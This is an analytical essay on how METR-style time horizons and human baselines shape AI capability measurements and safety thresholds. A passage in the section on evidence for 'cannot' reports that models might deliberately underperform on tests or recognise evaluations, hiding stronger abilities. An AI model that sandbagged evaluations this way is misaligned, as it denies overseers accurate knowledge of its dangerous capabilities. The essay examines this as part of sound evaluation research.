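A lopsided choice of tasks can bias a time horizon even when the human times are accurate. Time horizons are less sensitive than percentage scores to the mix of short and long tasks. Adding a hundred one-minute tasks to METR's collection would raise most systems' percentages but should barely move the fitted curve, because the curve accounts for how long each task takes people. It doesn't account for any other property of the tasks, so horizons come out too long if the four-hour tasks happen to suit AI systems, and too short if designers chose those tasks because AI systems fail them.

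### Keeping the questions that AI fails

For *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), nearly 1,000 experts wrote questions at the edge of their fields and first put each one to several leading models. The organisers rejected any question the models answered correctly. More than 70,000 attempts left about 13,000 questions for expert reviewers, who narrowed them down further. When the exam came out in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and o1 8%, while chatbots were scoring above 90% on popular tests. The University of Sydney (2026) attributes the contrast to this screening.

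Suppose a test has 100 questions. An AI system never solves 50 of them and solves each of the other 50 half the time, so its expected score is 25%. The designers run the system once and keep only the questions it fails. These include the 50 questions it never solves and about 25 of the others. On a second run, the system should solve half of those 25, for a score of about 17% on the 75 remaining questions. If the designers kept only questions that the system had failed three times in a row, its expected score would drop below 6%.

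People who solve 60% of both kinds of question would still score 60% after the first screening, but their lead over the system would grow from 35 points to 43, even though neither the system nor the questions' difficulty for people has changed.

The example also explains why the first models didn't score zero on Humanity's Last Exam. Models answer inconsistently, so they sometimes solve a question they failed during screening. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are partly by design and warn against reading much into small changes near zero.

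Screening can also distort comparisons between AI systems. Suppose two systems each reliably solve 50 of 100 questions, and 40 of those are the same. If the designers screen with the first system, they remove the 50 questions it can solve. It then scores 0% on the remaining 50, while the second system solves 10 of them and scores 20%, although the two were equally good on the full set. A model released after the screening can gain the same advantage, which makes part of its lead over older models an artefact. The best models reached 40 to 50% on Humanity's Last Exam by early 2026, far more than chance could produce, but screening makes the size of the rise hard to interpret.

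Screening is still reasonable, because a test that leaves room for improvement can rank future models long after an ordinary exam has saturated. But a screened test can't measure how far AI was behind people when the test was made.

METR's selection is milder. In its January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) says that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. Choosing tasks that models can't do yet tends to make current horizons too short, while leaving out tasks that AI might not be able to do for a decade tends to make later horizons too long. Together, these biases tend to make the measured growth too fast. METR tries to make the tasks equally fair to people and models, but accepts that some bias may remain.

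### Leaving out messy work

A task can get a measured place on METR's scale only if people can finish it and a program can mark it. Both conditions favour tidy tasks. METR's 2025 paper, which Transformer quotes at length, lists several differences from real work. Answers must fit a format that a program can check, so the tasks require less judgement. The solver doesn't deal with other people or AI agents, rarely has to ration a limited resource, and works in a setting that only the solver changes. A single mistake rarely ruins an attempt. METR avoided tasks where it would, partly to keep down the cost of collecting human times, so the need for a human yardstick influenced which tasks were included.

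METR gave a "messiness" score to each task that takes people a minute or more, with one point for each of 16 messy features the task had. The average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas METR thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. None of the models in the study, which ended in early 2025, solved more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Transformer's article argues that this low success rate should have been METR's main result.

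METR found that models did worse on messier tasks even after controlling for task length, which matters because messier tasks may also be longer. But success rates rose at a similar pace on the messier and the tidier half of the tasks, so messiness seems to have affected the level of the horizon more than its growth. METR's collection had no tasks with a messiness score above 8, so this may not hold for messier work.

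Automated scoring leaves out another part of real work. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an AI agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. METR scored the results with the projects' own tests, then had people review one attempt per task for faults in the core function, missing tests, poor documentation, bad formatting and other weaknesses in the code. The agent passed the tests 38% of the time, but none of the submissions reviewed was good enough to merge into the project without changes.

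Eighteen tasks are very few, but METR found a similar problem in a larger study in March 2026. Baker (2026) reports in *Passing tests are not enough* that METR reviewed 296 AI-written changes for problems from SWE-bench Verified. The projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the benchmark's tests. According to a summary on daily.dev, their reasons included poor code quality, damage to unrelated code and failures of the core function. The study also found weaker evidence that quality was improving more slowly than benchmark scores. If so, program-marked tests would exaggerate the pace of progress as well as its level. METR doesn't treat the rejections as a limit on what the models can do, because the agents had no chance to respond to comments and try again, as a human developer would.

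METR's baseliners didn't have to satisfy a maintainer either. Their times are for work that passes the marking program, so the comparison between people and AI systems is fair by that standard. It misleads only when someone takes a four-hour horizon to mean four hours' worth of ready-to-use work, because the horizon for such work is shorter.

### Too few long tasks

In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks to its collection and removed 15, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only 5 of these 31 tasks, compared with 6 of the 14 in the old collection, and estimated the rest.

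The new collection changed the horizons of models that had not changed at all.

| Model | 50% horizon, old collection | 50% horizon, new collection | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
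| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

On the old tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 34 times as long as that of the later version of GPT-4, or 5.1 doublings. On the new tasks, it was 89 times as long, or 6.5 doublings. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days on the old tasks to 89 days on the new ones. Its estimate for the whole period since 2019 stayed at about seven months, although METR reused its old figures for the earliest models.

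METR changed its testing software at the same time, but found that this explained relatively little of the differences. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of updating the collection without a rigid rule for what to include. Every new horizon estimate fell within or near its old confidence interval, so the new estimates did not contradict the old ones. But a reader who saw only the two doubling times could easily have concluded that AI progress had sped up.

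The larger collection was soon too easy as well. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart in February and, after correcting a mistake in its curve fitting in March, put the model's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval of roughly 5 to 66 hours. METR calculates such intervals by *bootstrapping*. It repeatedly draws a new collection at random from the existing one, so that some tasks appear several times and others not at all, and refits the curve each time. Claude Opus 4.6 failed few of the long tasks, so a draw that leaves out several of those failures produces a curve that falls very slowly and doesn't reach 50% until far beyond the longest task. The upper limit of 66 hours is therefore an extrapolation, since no task in the collection takes more than 30 hours.

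METR's formula also explains why the interval extends so much further above the estimate than below it. The horizon is $2^{a/b}$ minutes, so a small change in the slope $b$ changes it a lot. For example, $a = 3.9$ and $b = 0.41$ roughly fit Claude Opus 4.6 and give a horizon of 12 hours. With $b$ 0.05 higher, the horizon would be 6 hours; with $b$ 0.05 lower, it would be 30 hours.

Failures on very easy tasks can also lengthen the 50% horizon, because they flatten the fitted curve. When METR (2026) recalculated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as if the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

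METR calls readings above 16 hours unreliable because, as The Decoder reports, only 5 of the 228 tasks are that long. Even if those tasks were a random sample of 16-hour work, a system that solved three of the five could have a true success rate from about 15% to 95%. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May, was the first model with a reading above 16 hours, and METR gives no precise figures above that limit. The remedy is to add more long tasks, as Kinniment and colleagues did in November, but they are expensive to make.

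### Training on the same kinds of task

AI developers can also change what a benchmark measures without changing its tasks. If they train a system on security contests, a three-hour contest becomes easier for the system but still takes a person three hours. The system's time horizon grows, even if other three-hour jobs are as hard for it as before.

The essay *How to game the METR plot* argues that METR's chart was easy to game in 2025. The best models' horizons that year were mostly between one and four hours, and the original collection had only 14 tasks in that range. METR had published descriptions of its tasks, and most of those in the range were security contests and machine-learning problems. A developer could buy or generate similar problems for training, and one or two more successes out of 14 would noticeably lengthen the horizon. The essay doesn't claim that any developer did this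 to look good on the chart. Developers have commercial reasons to train on such work, and OpenAI had openly targeted it in its coding models.

A lack of such training could shorten a horizon in the same way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours and none of those that take two to four hours, which kept its 50% horizon just under an hour. The longer group had only six tasks, most of them security contests. The essay suggests that Anthropic may have held back from training the model on hacking for safety reasons, but gives no direct evidence.

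METR largely accepts the complaint. In its January note, it points out that any task a program can grade can also be used for reinforcement learning. To avoid overestimating how well AI systems do real work, METR would therefore have to build more realistic problems than the AI companies do, which it admits is hard.

Some critics suspect that models have memorised answers. Transformer's article traced 35 of the 46 task families from the main source of METR's original collection. Eleven had tasks with public solutions, and another ten had public tasks. METR tested for memorisation in March 2026 by leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that it had made public. Most models' 50% horizons rose or fell by no more than 5 to 10%, but that of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

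Nearly all of that drop came from a handful of long research-engineering tasks. On four of them, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 0% to 50% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 86% to 100% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. Opus 4.6 is also unusually good in general at making a program run faster or a model perform better, which is what these tasks involve. METR suspects that the drop only illustrates how much a few tasks can matter. That is plausible, but it means a handful of tasks can move the horizon by almost five hours. The check against private tasks also can't detect training on similar problems, since the private tasks come from the same fields.

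The essay also argues that the type of curve METR fits produces exponential growth almost automatically. A METR employee replied in the comments by fitting a cruder curve, which also gave exponential growth. The employee attributed this to the tasks being spread fairly evenly over the logarithm of human time, while models' overall scores rise by a roughly constant amount each year. Another commenter put the scores of o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 66%, 70% and 75%. On the old collection, that nine-point rise takes the horizon from about an hour and a half to almost five hours. The employee's reply shows that the type of curve is not responsible for the exponential growth, but also that each extra success raises the horizon a lot.

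METR's broader defence is that the long-run growth rate matters more than any one model's horizon. That defence works only against selection effects that stay constant over time. Training on benchmark-like tasks has probably increased, because reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers became much more common after 2024, and this could explain some of the recent speed-up in horizons. METR's finding that performance on messier tasks improved at the same pace is somewhat reassuring, but it covers only models released up to early 2025. Repeating the comparison with 2026 models would be a much better test.

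## What human data cost and what could replace them

Timing more people on longer tasks would settle several of the disputes about METR's chart, but it is expensive. Suppose an evaluator wants $k$ successful attempts at each of $N$ tasks. The cost is roughly

$$\text{cost} = N\left(d + \frac{k\,h\,w}{s}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the cost of designing and checking one task, $h$ is the average length of an attempt in hours, $w$ is the hourly pay, and $s$ is the share of attempts that succeed. Dividing by $s$ accounts for failed attempts. About half of the attempts at METR's longer tasks failed, so each usable time measurement required about two attempts.

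Most of METR's human data come from two collections. HCAST has 563 attempts totaling more than 1,500 hours, and RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering tasks, has 71 attempts of eight hours each. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, according to the journalist Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. At that rate, the 2,529 hours of human work in the 2025 study would cost about $126,000, before bonuses, task design and staff time. GPQA, whose 448 science questions each take people minutes, cost around $100,000, or about $220 a question.

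Longer tasks cost far more. Two successful attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks take 3,200 hours, and the human data alone could easily cost more than a million dollars. At $50 an hour, pay would total only $160,000 if nobody failed and that rate attracted the right people. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report that METR cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour in a study of AI tools, and say they believe the lower rate affected who took part. At $150 an hour, with half of all attempts failing after a full 32 hours, pay for the fifty tasks would total $960,000. If only a fifth of attempts succeeded, as METR's data imply for 16-hour tasks, it would total $2.4 million.

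These costs also grow with AI progress. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, tasks must become about ten times as long each year to match them. The table starts from the 40-hour horizon of November 2026 and shows the pay for two attempts at each of fifty tasks, assuming every attempt succeeds.

| Date | Hours per attempt | Total hours | Pay at $50 an hour | Pay at $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
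| November 2026 | 40 | 4,000 | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| November 2027 | 400 | 40,000 | $2 million | $6 million |
| November 2028 | 4,000 | 400,000 | $20 million | $60 million |

At a seven-month doubling time, an attempt in November 2028 would take only about 430 hours.

Recruitment and calendar time may limit data collection more than money does. Lee doubts that METR could find many experienced programmers for tasks that last several weeks, since many would have to leave their jobs. A 400-hour attempt occupies one person for ten weeks, and at the recent pace, AI horizons would grow by more than half in that time. They would double during an attempt of around 620 hours.

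### More attempts or more tasks

With a fixed budget, an evaluator can pay for more attempts at existing tasks or build new ones. More attempts give a better estimate of how long each task takes people. But tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in how hard they are for AI, and only more tasks can average out those differences. If both kinds of variation are measured in doublings of human time, the variance of an estimated horizon is roughly

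$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_{\text{task}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{attempt}}^2}{n}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of successful attempts per task. A second attempt at every task halves only the second term, whereas more tasks reduce both. If one successful attempt costs $c$, two attempts per task give more precision for the money than one only when

$$d > 2c\,\frac{\sigma_{\text{task}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{attempt}}^2}$$

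In METR's data, about 80% of attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's typical time, so $\sigma_{\text{attempt}}$ is about 1.2 doublings. The average slope of METR's curves, 0.60 per doubling, implies that $\sigma_{\text{task}}$ is about 3 doublings, which includes some chance variation in the AI systems' runs. These rough estimates imply that a second attempt is worth buying only if designing a task costs at least about 12 times as much as one attempt.

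At $50 an hour, the break-even design cost for a one-hour task is about $600, and a carefully checked task could easily cost more. The break-even cost rises to about $19,000 for a 32-hour task and $96,000 for a 160-hour task. METR's practice of collecting around four attempts per task therefore makes sense for short tasks, but for week-long ones the money would usually be better spent on new tasks.

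Two pieces of evidence support this. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. If the two sources of error are independent, adding about 30% more tasks of the same kind would narrow the intervals as much as having perfect human times. By contrast, METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which METR then estimated at 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20 hours.

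One attempt per task is still risky. The attempt may fail, leaving no completion time, and one successful attempt isn't enough to tell whether the person was unusually fast. Noise in the times for the longest tasks also biases the best systems' time horizons upwards. A sensible compromise is to time most long tasks once and repeat a random few to estimate how noisy the single times are.

### Inferring human times from AI results

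*BRIDGE*, a method from early 2026, tries to avoid most of this expense by working out how long a task takes people from which AI models can do it. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, proceed in four steps:

1. They build a table of which models solved which tasks. It covers METR's original 170 tasks and four other benchmarks, and 51% of its cells are filled.
2. They fit the two-parameter model to the table, which gives every task a difficulty and a slope and every model an ability.
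3. For METR's tasks, which already have human times, they fit a straight line that relates difficulty to the logarithm of human time.
4. They use that line to convert the difficulty of any other task into an estimated human time.

On METR's tasks, difficulty accounts for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time, and each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the time by 2.26. If a task of difficulty 1 takes a person 30 minutes, one of difficulty 4 should take $30 \times 2.26^3$ minutes, or almost six hours. A model's time horizon is the human time that corresponds to its ability.

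Liu and colleagues tested the line on tasks whose human times they had not used to fit it. For Cybench, a set of security contest problems, 92.3% of the predictions were between half and twice the recorded human time. That percentage is probably high largely because the times fall in a narrow range. The predictions accounted for only 45% of the variation, and guessing the same typical time for every problem would have produced errors only about a third larger.

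The recorded times are also those of the first of many teams to solve each problem. That team should be faster than a typical METR baseliner, so a method calibrated on METR's baseliners should predict longer times. Its estimates closely match the contest times instead, so they may be too short for an ordinary professional.

On SWE-bench Verified, the predicted times rose from each of the developers' time bands to the next, and they matched the bands better than two alternatives did. Simply converting the models' success rates into times gave results that were too short, and asking Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 for estimates gave times that were too close together. But the bands are themselves expert estimates, and METR's small check found the shortest one unreliable.

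BRIDGE estimates that the best models at the end of 2025 had a horizon of roughly two hours, with a doubling time of about six months. METR's own estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which BRIDGE ranks first, was nearly five hours. Liu and colleagues present the similar growth rate as independent validation of METR's trend, but it is only partly independent because BRIDGE derives the line that converts ability into hours from METR's human times. If METR had overestimated the times of its long tasks, the line would be too steep and BRIDGE would also exaggerate the growth.

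### Where the conversion fails

BRIDGE's straight line is least reliable for very long tasks, which are the ones evaluators most want to avoid timing. Liu and colleagues left out the Cybench problems that no model had solved, because AI results can't give such problems a reliable difficulty. BRIDGE therefore can't give a useful time estimate for a task beyond every current system. Once some systems succeed, it can give one, but the estimate may rest on a line fitted to much shorter tasks. Even within METR's range, Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch, so AI results can't be used to distinguish a 3-minute task from a 25-minute one.

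Training models on benchmark-like tasks lengthens their horizons on METR's scale but would shorten BRIDGE's estimates of human time. If training makes a three-hour security contest problem easy for new models, and enough of their results enter the table, BRIDGE's difficulty estimate for the problem would fall, and its estimate of human time would drop to perhaps one hour. If the training also made METR's own tasks easier, recalculating the line would hide some of the error, but only for tasks of similar kinds.

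The conversion is also doubtful in fields where human time predicts AI difficulty poorly. Liu and colleagues apply their line to GDPval, a set of work tasks from 44 occupations, using Gemini 3 Pro to judge the answers, but they don't compare the resulting times with human measurements. In Mertens and colleagues' study of occupational tasks, models' success hardly depended on human time, so a line from software engineering is a poor guide for such tasks.

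The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a similar failure. The organisation built an AI judge to decide whether a client would accept a model's work, and set the threshold so that the judge's acceptance rate for four earlier models matched people's combined rate of 3.3%. The judge then accepted far too much of the work of two newer models. It rates finished work rather than difficulty, but its failure shows that a judge calibrated on one generation of models can be wrong about the next.

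### Asking language models to rate difficulty

A cheaper substitute is to show a language model the task and ask how hard it would be for people. This needs no AI test results and can be used even on tasks that every system fails. Li and colleagues gave 21 models each question and its correct answer from the four student exams described earlier, and asked them to estimate the difficulty. The average rank correlation with students' results was 0.28, ranging from 0.13 on the medical exam to 0.41 on SAT mathematics.

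Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-4.1 had the best average correlation, 0.44, while the more capable GPT-5 averaged 0.34. The models generally rated the questions as easier than students found them, and their ratings agreed more with one another than with the students' results. Adding more models therefore won't reliably remove their errors. On SAT mathematics, combining the best 14 models raised the correlation to 0.66, but adding weaker ones lowered it again.

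In Li and colleagues' study, difficulty inferred from the models' own errors has an average correlation of 0.28 with difficulty for the students. This is the same as for a typical model's ratings but well below the correlation for GPT-4.1's. Li and colleagues write that the error-based measure matches the students "even worse" than the ratings do, but their figures support this only for the better raters.

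Li and colleagues also told the models to act as weak, average or strong students. In these roles, the models' accuracy usually changed by less than one percentage point, so a model playing a weak student still got most of the hard questions right. Single roles had erratic effects on the ratings. Averaging the ratings from all the prompts raised the mean correlation from 0.28 to 0.35, which the researchers attribute to noise cancelling out rather than to success in imitating students.

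Language models estimated times instead of difficulty ratings for WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning problems. The benchmark's creator couldn't afford to pay people, so four models estimated how long a typical AI researcher without AI help would need to reach each of five scores on 17 tasks. The models saw detailed task descriptions and, where available, sample programs that had achieved various scores. Even so, their estimates for the same task sometimes differed more than tenfold.

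By those estimates, the best models' horizons grew from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling every 4.8 months. The creator had separately estimated times for three of the tasks, which were a third of the models' estimates for the lowest score and an eighth for the highest. Correcting the models' estimates to match cut the horizons by a similar factor but lengthened the doubling time only to 5.7 months, so the correction affects the trend much less than the level. But nobody has timed people on these tasks, and one person's guesses for three tasks are weak evidence for a correction.

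Models also misjudge what is hard for themselves. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested 38 models on 60 graduate microeconomics problems. Adding an irrelevant passage, typically 37 words long, to each problem left the correct answer unchanged but lowered the models' accuracy by 12.3 percentage points. On average, the models still rated the altered problems as easier than the originals. Li and colleagues found a similar weakness on the student exams. Given one question a model got wrong and one it got right, the model had rated the one it got wrong as harder only 56% of the time on average, barely better than chance.

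Akimitsu's study has no human data, so it can't show whether the passage would mislead people too. But it does show that a model's rating can move in the opposite direction from its performance, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use such ratings to decide which tasks to give the model.

The simulated pupils in *Take Out Your Calculators* and Lugoloobi and colleagues' probes of models' internal activity tracked human difficulty much better. But both studies used mathematics problems, so neither is evidence that a model can estimate how many weeks a software project takes. The probes also need human difficulty data for training.

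Even poor estimates can reduce the amount of human data an evaluator needs. Suppose an evaluator wants the average logarithm of human time over a very large set of tasks. The evaluator has a cheap estimate for each task and times people on a random sample of tasks to correct the estimates. If the estimates account for a share $R^2$ of the variation in the true values, the evaluator needs only $1 - R^2$ times as many timed tasks to reach the same precision as without the estimates.

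| Source of the estimates | $R^2$ | Timed tasks needed instead of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| BRIDGE on Cybench | 0.45 | 55 |
| GPT-4.1, if it rated task length as well as exam difficulty | about 0.19 | 81 |
| The average model in the exam study, on the same assumption | about 0.08 | 92 |

The sample has to include some of the longest tasks, which account for most of the cost. If the evaluator times only short tasks, the correction for long tasks is another extrapolation.

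### Trials that need no difficulty scale

Some questions about AI don't require a difficulty scale. An *uplift* trial measures how much AI helps people by comparing groups who work with different tools. METR's November 2026 pilot compared people using Claude Opus 4.6 with people using Claude Fable 5. Both groups had the same task, so METR didn't need to know how hard it was. It measured a speed-up of about 1.8 times from the newer model. Such a trial can also be cheap. The 160 hours that one person would spend on a month-long task are enough for 20 people to work eight hours each.

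Comparing two AI models also avoids a problem that spoiled METR's second study of developers working with and without AI. After the study began in August 2025, a growing number of developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If those who benefit most from AI don't take part, the study will underestimate the benefit. Becker and colleagues add that their time measurements were unreliable for developers who ran several AI agents at once. People may be just as reluctant to work without AI when they are timed for a difficulty scale, which would make baseliners harder to find and less typical of working engineers.

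However, the pilot can't show how much faster people work with Fable 5 than without AI. It also covered only one task, on which a computer can measure progress. The models might differ much less in how well they help someone choose a research question.

Surveying workers about their jobs covers more kinds of work, but their answers may be wrong. In a METR survey published in May 2026, 349 technical workers reported a median gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work from AI. METR sees reasons to doubt gains that large, and developers in its 2025 trial believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

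People also choose different tasks once they have AI. METR calls this *task substitution* and warns that it can make estimates of uplift differ greatly depending on whether they measure old tasks, new tasks or the value of the work. Suppose AI cuts the time to make a chart from two hours to five minutes. That is a 24-fold speed-up, but the gain in value may be small if the person wouldn't have made the chart without AI. Studies with fixed tasks rule out substitution, so they leave out much of what AI changes about a job.

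Uplift trials can't replace a difficulty scale for judging what an AI system can do alone. A model could double a researcher's speed by handling routine coding and still be unable to finish the project unaided. Another might finish it unaided but save an expert little time, because the expert would check every line. Speed-ups also can't place systems tested on different tasks on a common scale. Once a model can complete METR's eight-hour task in minutes without help, the trial will need a new task, and METR won't be able to compare the new speed-ups directly with the old ones.

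## How the yardstick changes claims about dangerous capabilities

AI companies decide which safeguards a model needs by judging what it can do alone and what it could help people do. Their published safety frameworks set *capability thresholds*, the levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. Many thresholds refer to novices, experts or research teams, so a company needs some idea of what those people can do to apply them.

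### Human terms in safety thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) all set thresholds for weapons and AI research. AISI sets no thresholds for companies, but it sorts its cybersecurity tasks by human skill, from apprentice to expert. In December 2025, it associated the expert level with more than ten years' experience.

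| Threshold or level | Human term | What the definition fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known biological or chemical weapons | People with "basic technical backgrounds" | An undergraduate science degree, for example | How many of them must benefit, and how much |
| Anthropic, new weapons of this kind | One of a few "world-leading specialists" | A pool of perhaps hundreds; a team with millions of dollars; AI no better than in 2023 | How to test for expertise so few people have |
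| Anthropic, AI research | All its research scientists and engineers | Costs within a factor of 5 | Whether those people use AI tools |
| OpenAI, known biological or chemical weapons | A "novice" | A basic relevant background; tools from 2021 | What share of novices, and how long they have |
| OpenAI, AI research | A "mid-career research engineer" as an assistant | Researchers' output in 2024 as the baseline | Which kinds of work count |
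| Google, weapons | "Low to medium resourced actors" | A comparison without generative AI | How skilled they are |
| Google, AI research | "Any team of researchers at Google" | Roughly equal costs | Whether one team is enough or the AI must match every team |
| AISI, cybersecurity | An "expert" | More than ten years' experience | Tools and time allowed |

The details a threshold leaves out can matter more than the ones it states. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's threshold for novices could mean helping 0.01% of them or all of them. Among a million people with a basic technical background, 100 could make a weapon under the first reading and all of them could under the second.

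The companies also measure AI's help from different starting points. Suppose 1% of attempts at some step succeed with the tools of 2021, 2% with the best AI of 2023 and 4% with a new model. The new model quadruples the success rate compared with the 2021 tools but only doubles it compared with the 2023 AI.

For cyberattacks, OpenAI and Google name no human group. A model meets OpenAI's highest threshold, "Critical", if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a goal.

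### A threshold of 40 hours

None of these thresholds is stated in hours, but an earlier version of Anthropic's policy used one that was. Anthropic (2026) describes testing models in 2024 against a benchmark of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Such a rule looks easier to apply than one about "novices", but it depends heavily on how accurate the human completion times are.

Suppose a company must add safeguards once a model's 50% time horizon reaches 40 hours, and tests put the current model at 20. If the baseliners were unusually slow or fast, that estimate could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, as in ErnestScribbler's analysis. The true horizon could be anywhere from 9 to 46 hours, so the company can't tell from the data whether the model has reached 40.

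A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, it shifts the crossing date by a little over four months either way. If the true figure is 20 hours, the company's models will cross the line in 3.6 months. If it is 46 hours, they crossed it about three weeks ago, and if it is 9 hours, they will cross it in almost eight months.

The company could lower the trigger to allow for the error. If errors in the logarithm of the horizon follow a bell curve with a standard deviation equal to a factor of 2.3, a model measured at 20 hours has about a 20% chance of already being over the line. To keep that chance below 5%, the company would have to act at a measured horizon of about 10 hours. Google's framework similarly includes "alert thresholds", which are meant to flag a model before it reaches a dangerous level.

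The trigger also needs a margin for progress between tests. In 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between its evaluations from three months to six. Horizons now grow about 3.2-fold in six months, so the 10-hour trigger would have to drop to about 3 hours to keep the risk below 5% until the next test. If the original measurement was accurate, the company would then add safeguards about 13 months early.

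These margins hold only if everyone agrees on who counts as an expert. If the 20 hours came from timing outsiders like the contractors who worked on METR's own software, the horizon would be only 1 to 4 hours when measured against people who know the code. That difference is larger than the 2.3-fold error.

The rule must also specify a success rate. With the average slope of METR's curves, a model with a 20-hour horizon at 50% success would complete about 35% of 40-hour tasks. That may be too unreliable for an employer, but an attacker can retry, and ten independent attempts would have a 99% chance of at least one success. In practice, retries help less because a model's runs on the same task tend to all succeed or all fail. Even so, 50% is probably too high a success rate for a threshold meant to prevent misuse.

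### Evidence for "can" and for "cannot"

One verified success is enough to establish that a system can do a particular task. Evaluators have to check that the result is genuine and that nobody supplied the crucial step, but they don't need a difficulty scale. Human difficulty ratings matter when evaluators want to generalise from that success to other tasks.

A claim that a system *cannot* do something is much harder to support, because it covers attempts that nobody has made yet. Suppose a system fails all of $n$ tasks drawn at random from some kind of dangerous work. The highest success rate that is still consistent with this result, at 95% confidence, is

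$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

METR's January 2026 collection had only five tasks of 16 hours or more. If a system failed all five, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate would still be 45%, so it might be able to do almost half of such work. Lowering the limit to 10% takes 29 failed tasks, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300.

Evaluators often can't test the dangerous task itself, so they test easier or harmless ones and assume that a system that fails those would also fail the dangerous one. This works only if the difficulty scale predicts AI failure. Suppose a system completes 5% of 10-hour tasks. If its log-odds of success fall by 0.60 with each doubling of human time, as they do on average for METR's software tasks, it should complete about 0.5% of 160-hour tasks. If they fall by only 0.08, as in Mertens and colleagues' occupational tasks, it should complete 3.7%. Failure on the shorter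 tasks is far less reassuring in the second case.

Tests must also draw out the system's full abilities. Google notes that outsiders might put much more effort into this than the company does, so its tests for misuse have to be conservative. It worries less about such a gap for AI research, because it doesn't expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into it than Google does. A model might also underperform on purpose, in which case OpenAI's framework calls for a conservative upper estimate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may have stronger hidden abilities, or recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

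Failed tasks are the main evidence that a system lacks a dangerous capability, and few remain once a test is saturated, meaning that the system solves nearly every task. Saturation doesn't prove that the system is dangerous either, since the hardest test may still be easier than the real task. Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It concluded that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It therefore relied partly on the judgement of its own employees. In a survey, 16 of its researchers did not think the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote colleague.

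Kinniment and colleagues also describe capabilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure" in the title of METR's November update. Their week-long tasks were hard enough that models could again fail some of them, but most of the human completion times were estimated.

### False reassurance and false alarm

Errors in the yardstick can make a system look safer or more dangerous than it is. The table shows their effects under a rule based on time horizons.

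| Error | Measured horizon | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Baseliners are slower than the experts the rule has in mind | Too long | False alarm |
| Human times come only from the quickest people, who finished | Too short | False reassurance |
| Designers kept tasks because AI systems fail them | Too short | False reassurance |
| Developers trained the system on similar tasks | Too long for other work | False alarm |
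| The marking program accepts work an expert would reject | Too long | False alarm |
| Evaluators gave the system poor tools, or it held back | Too short | False reassurance |

An error does no harm if it affects the threshold and the measurement equally. If experts overestimate all times by a factor of two, they might set the threshold at 40 hours for an attack that takes 20, but they would also double the system's measured horizon, so the comparison would still be right. The comparison goes wrong when one group sets the threshold and another times the tasks.

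Training on similar tasks doesn't always cause false alarms. A model trained on security contests really has become better at hacking, and that improvement should count toward a cyber threshold.

### AI research

OpenAI's November 2026 report on its own research rates tasks by how long they would take a person. In October, the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that success varied by kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

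If all these tasks take people about the same time, the success rates can be converted into rough time horizons. The table uses a task time of 2.8 hours (the geometric mean of two and four hours) and METR's average slope of 0.60.

| Kind of work | Success rate | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Checking training runs | 79% | 13 hours |
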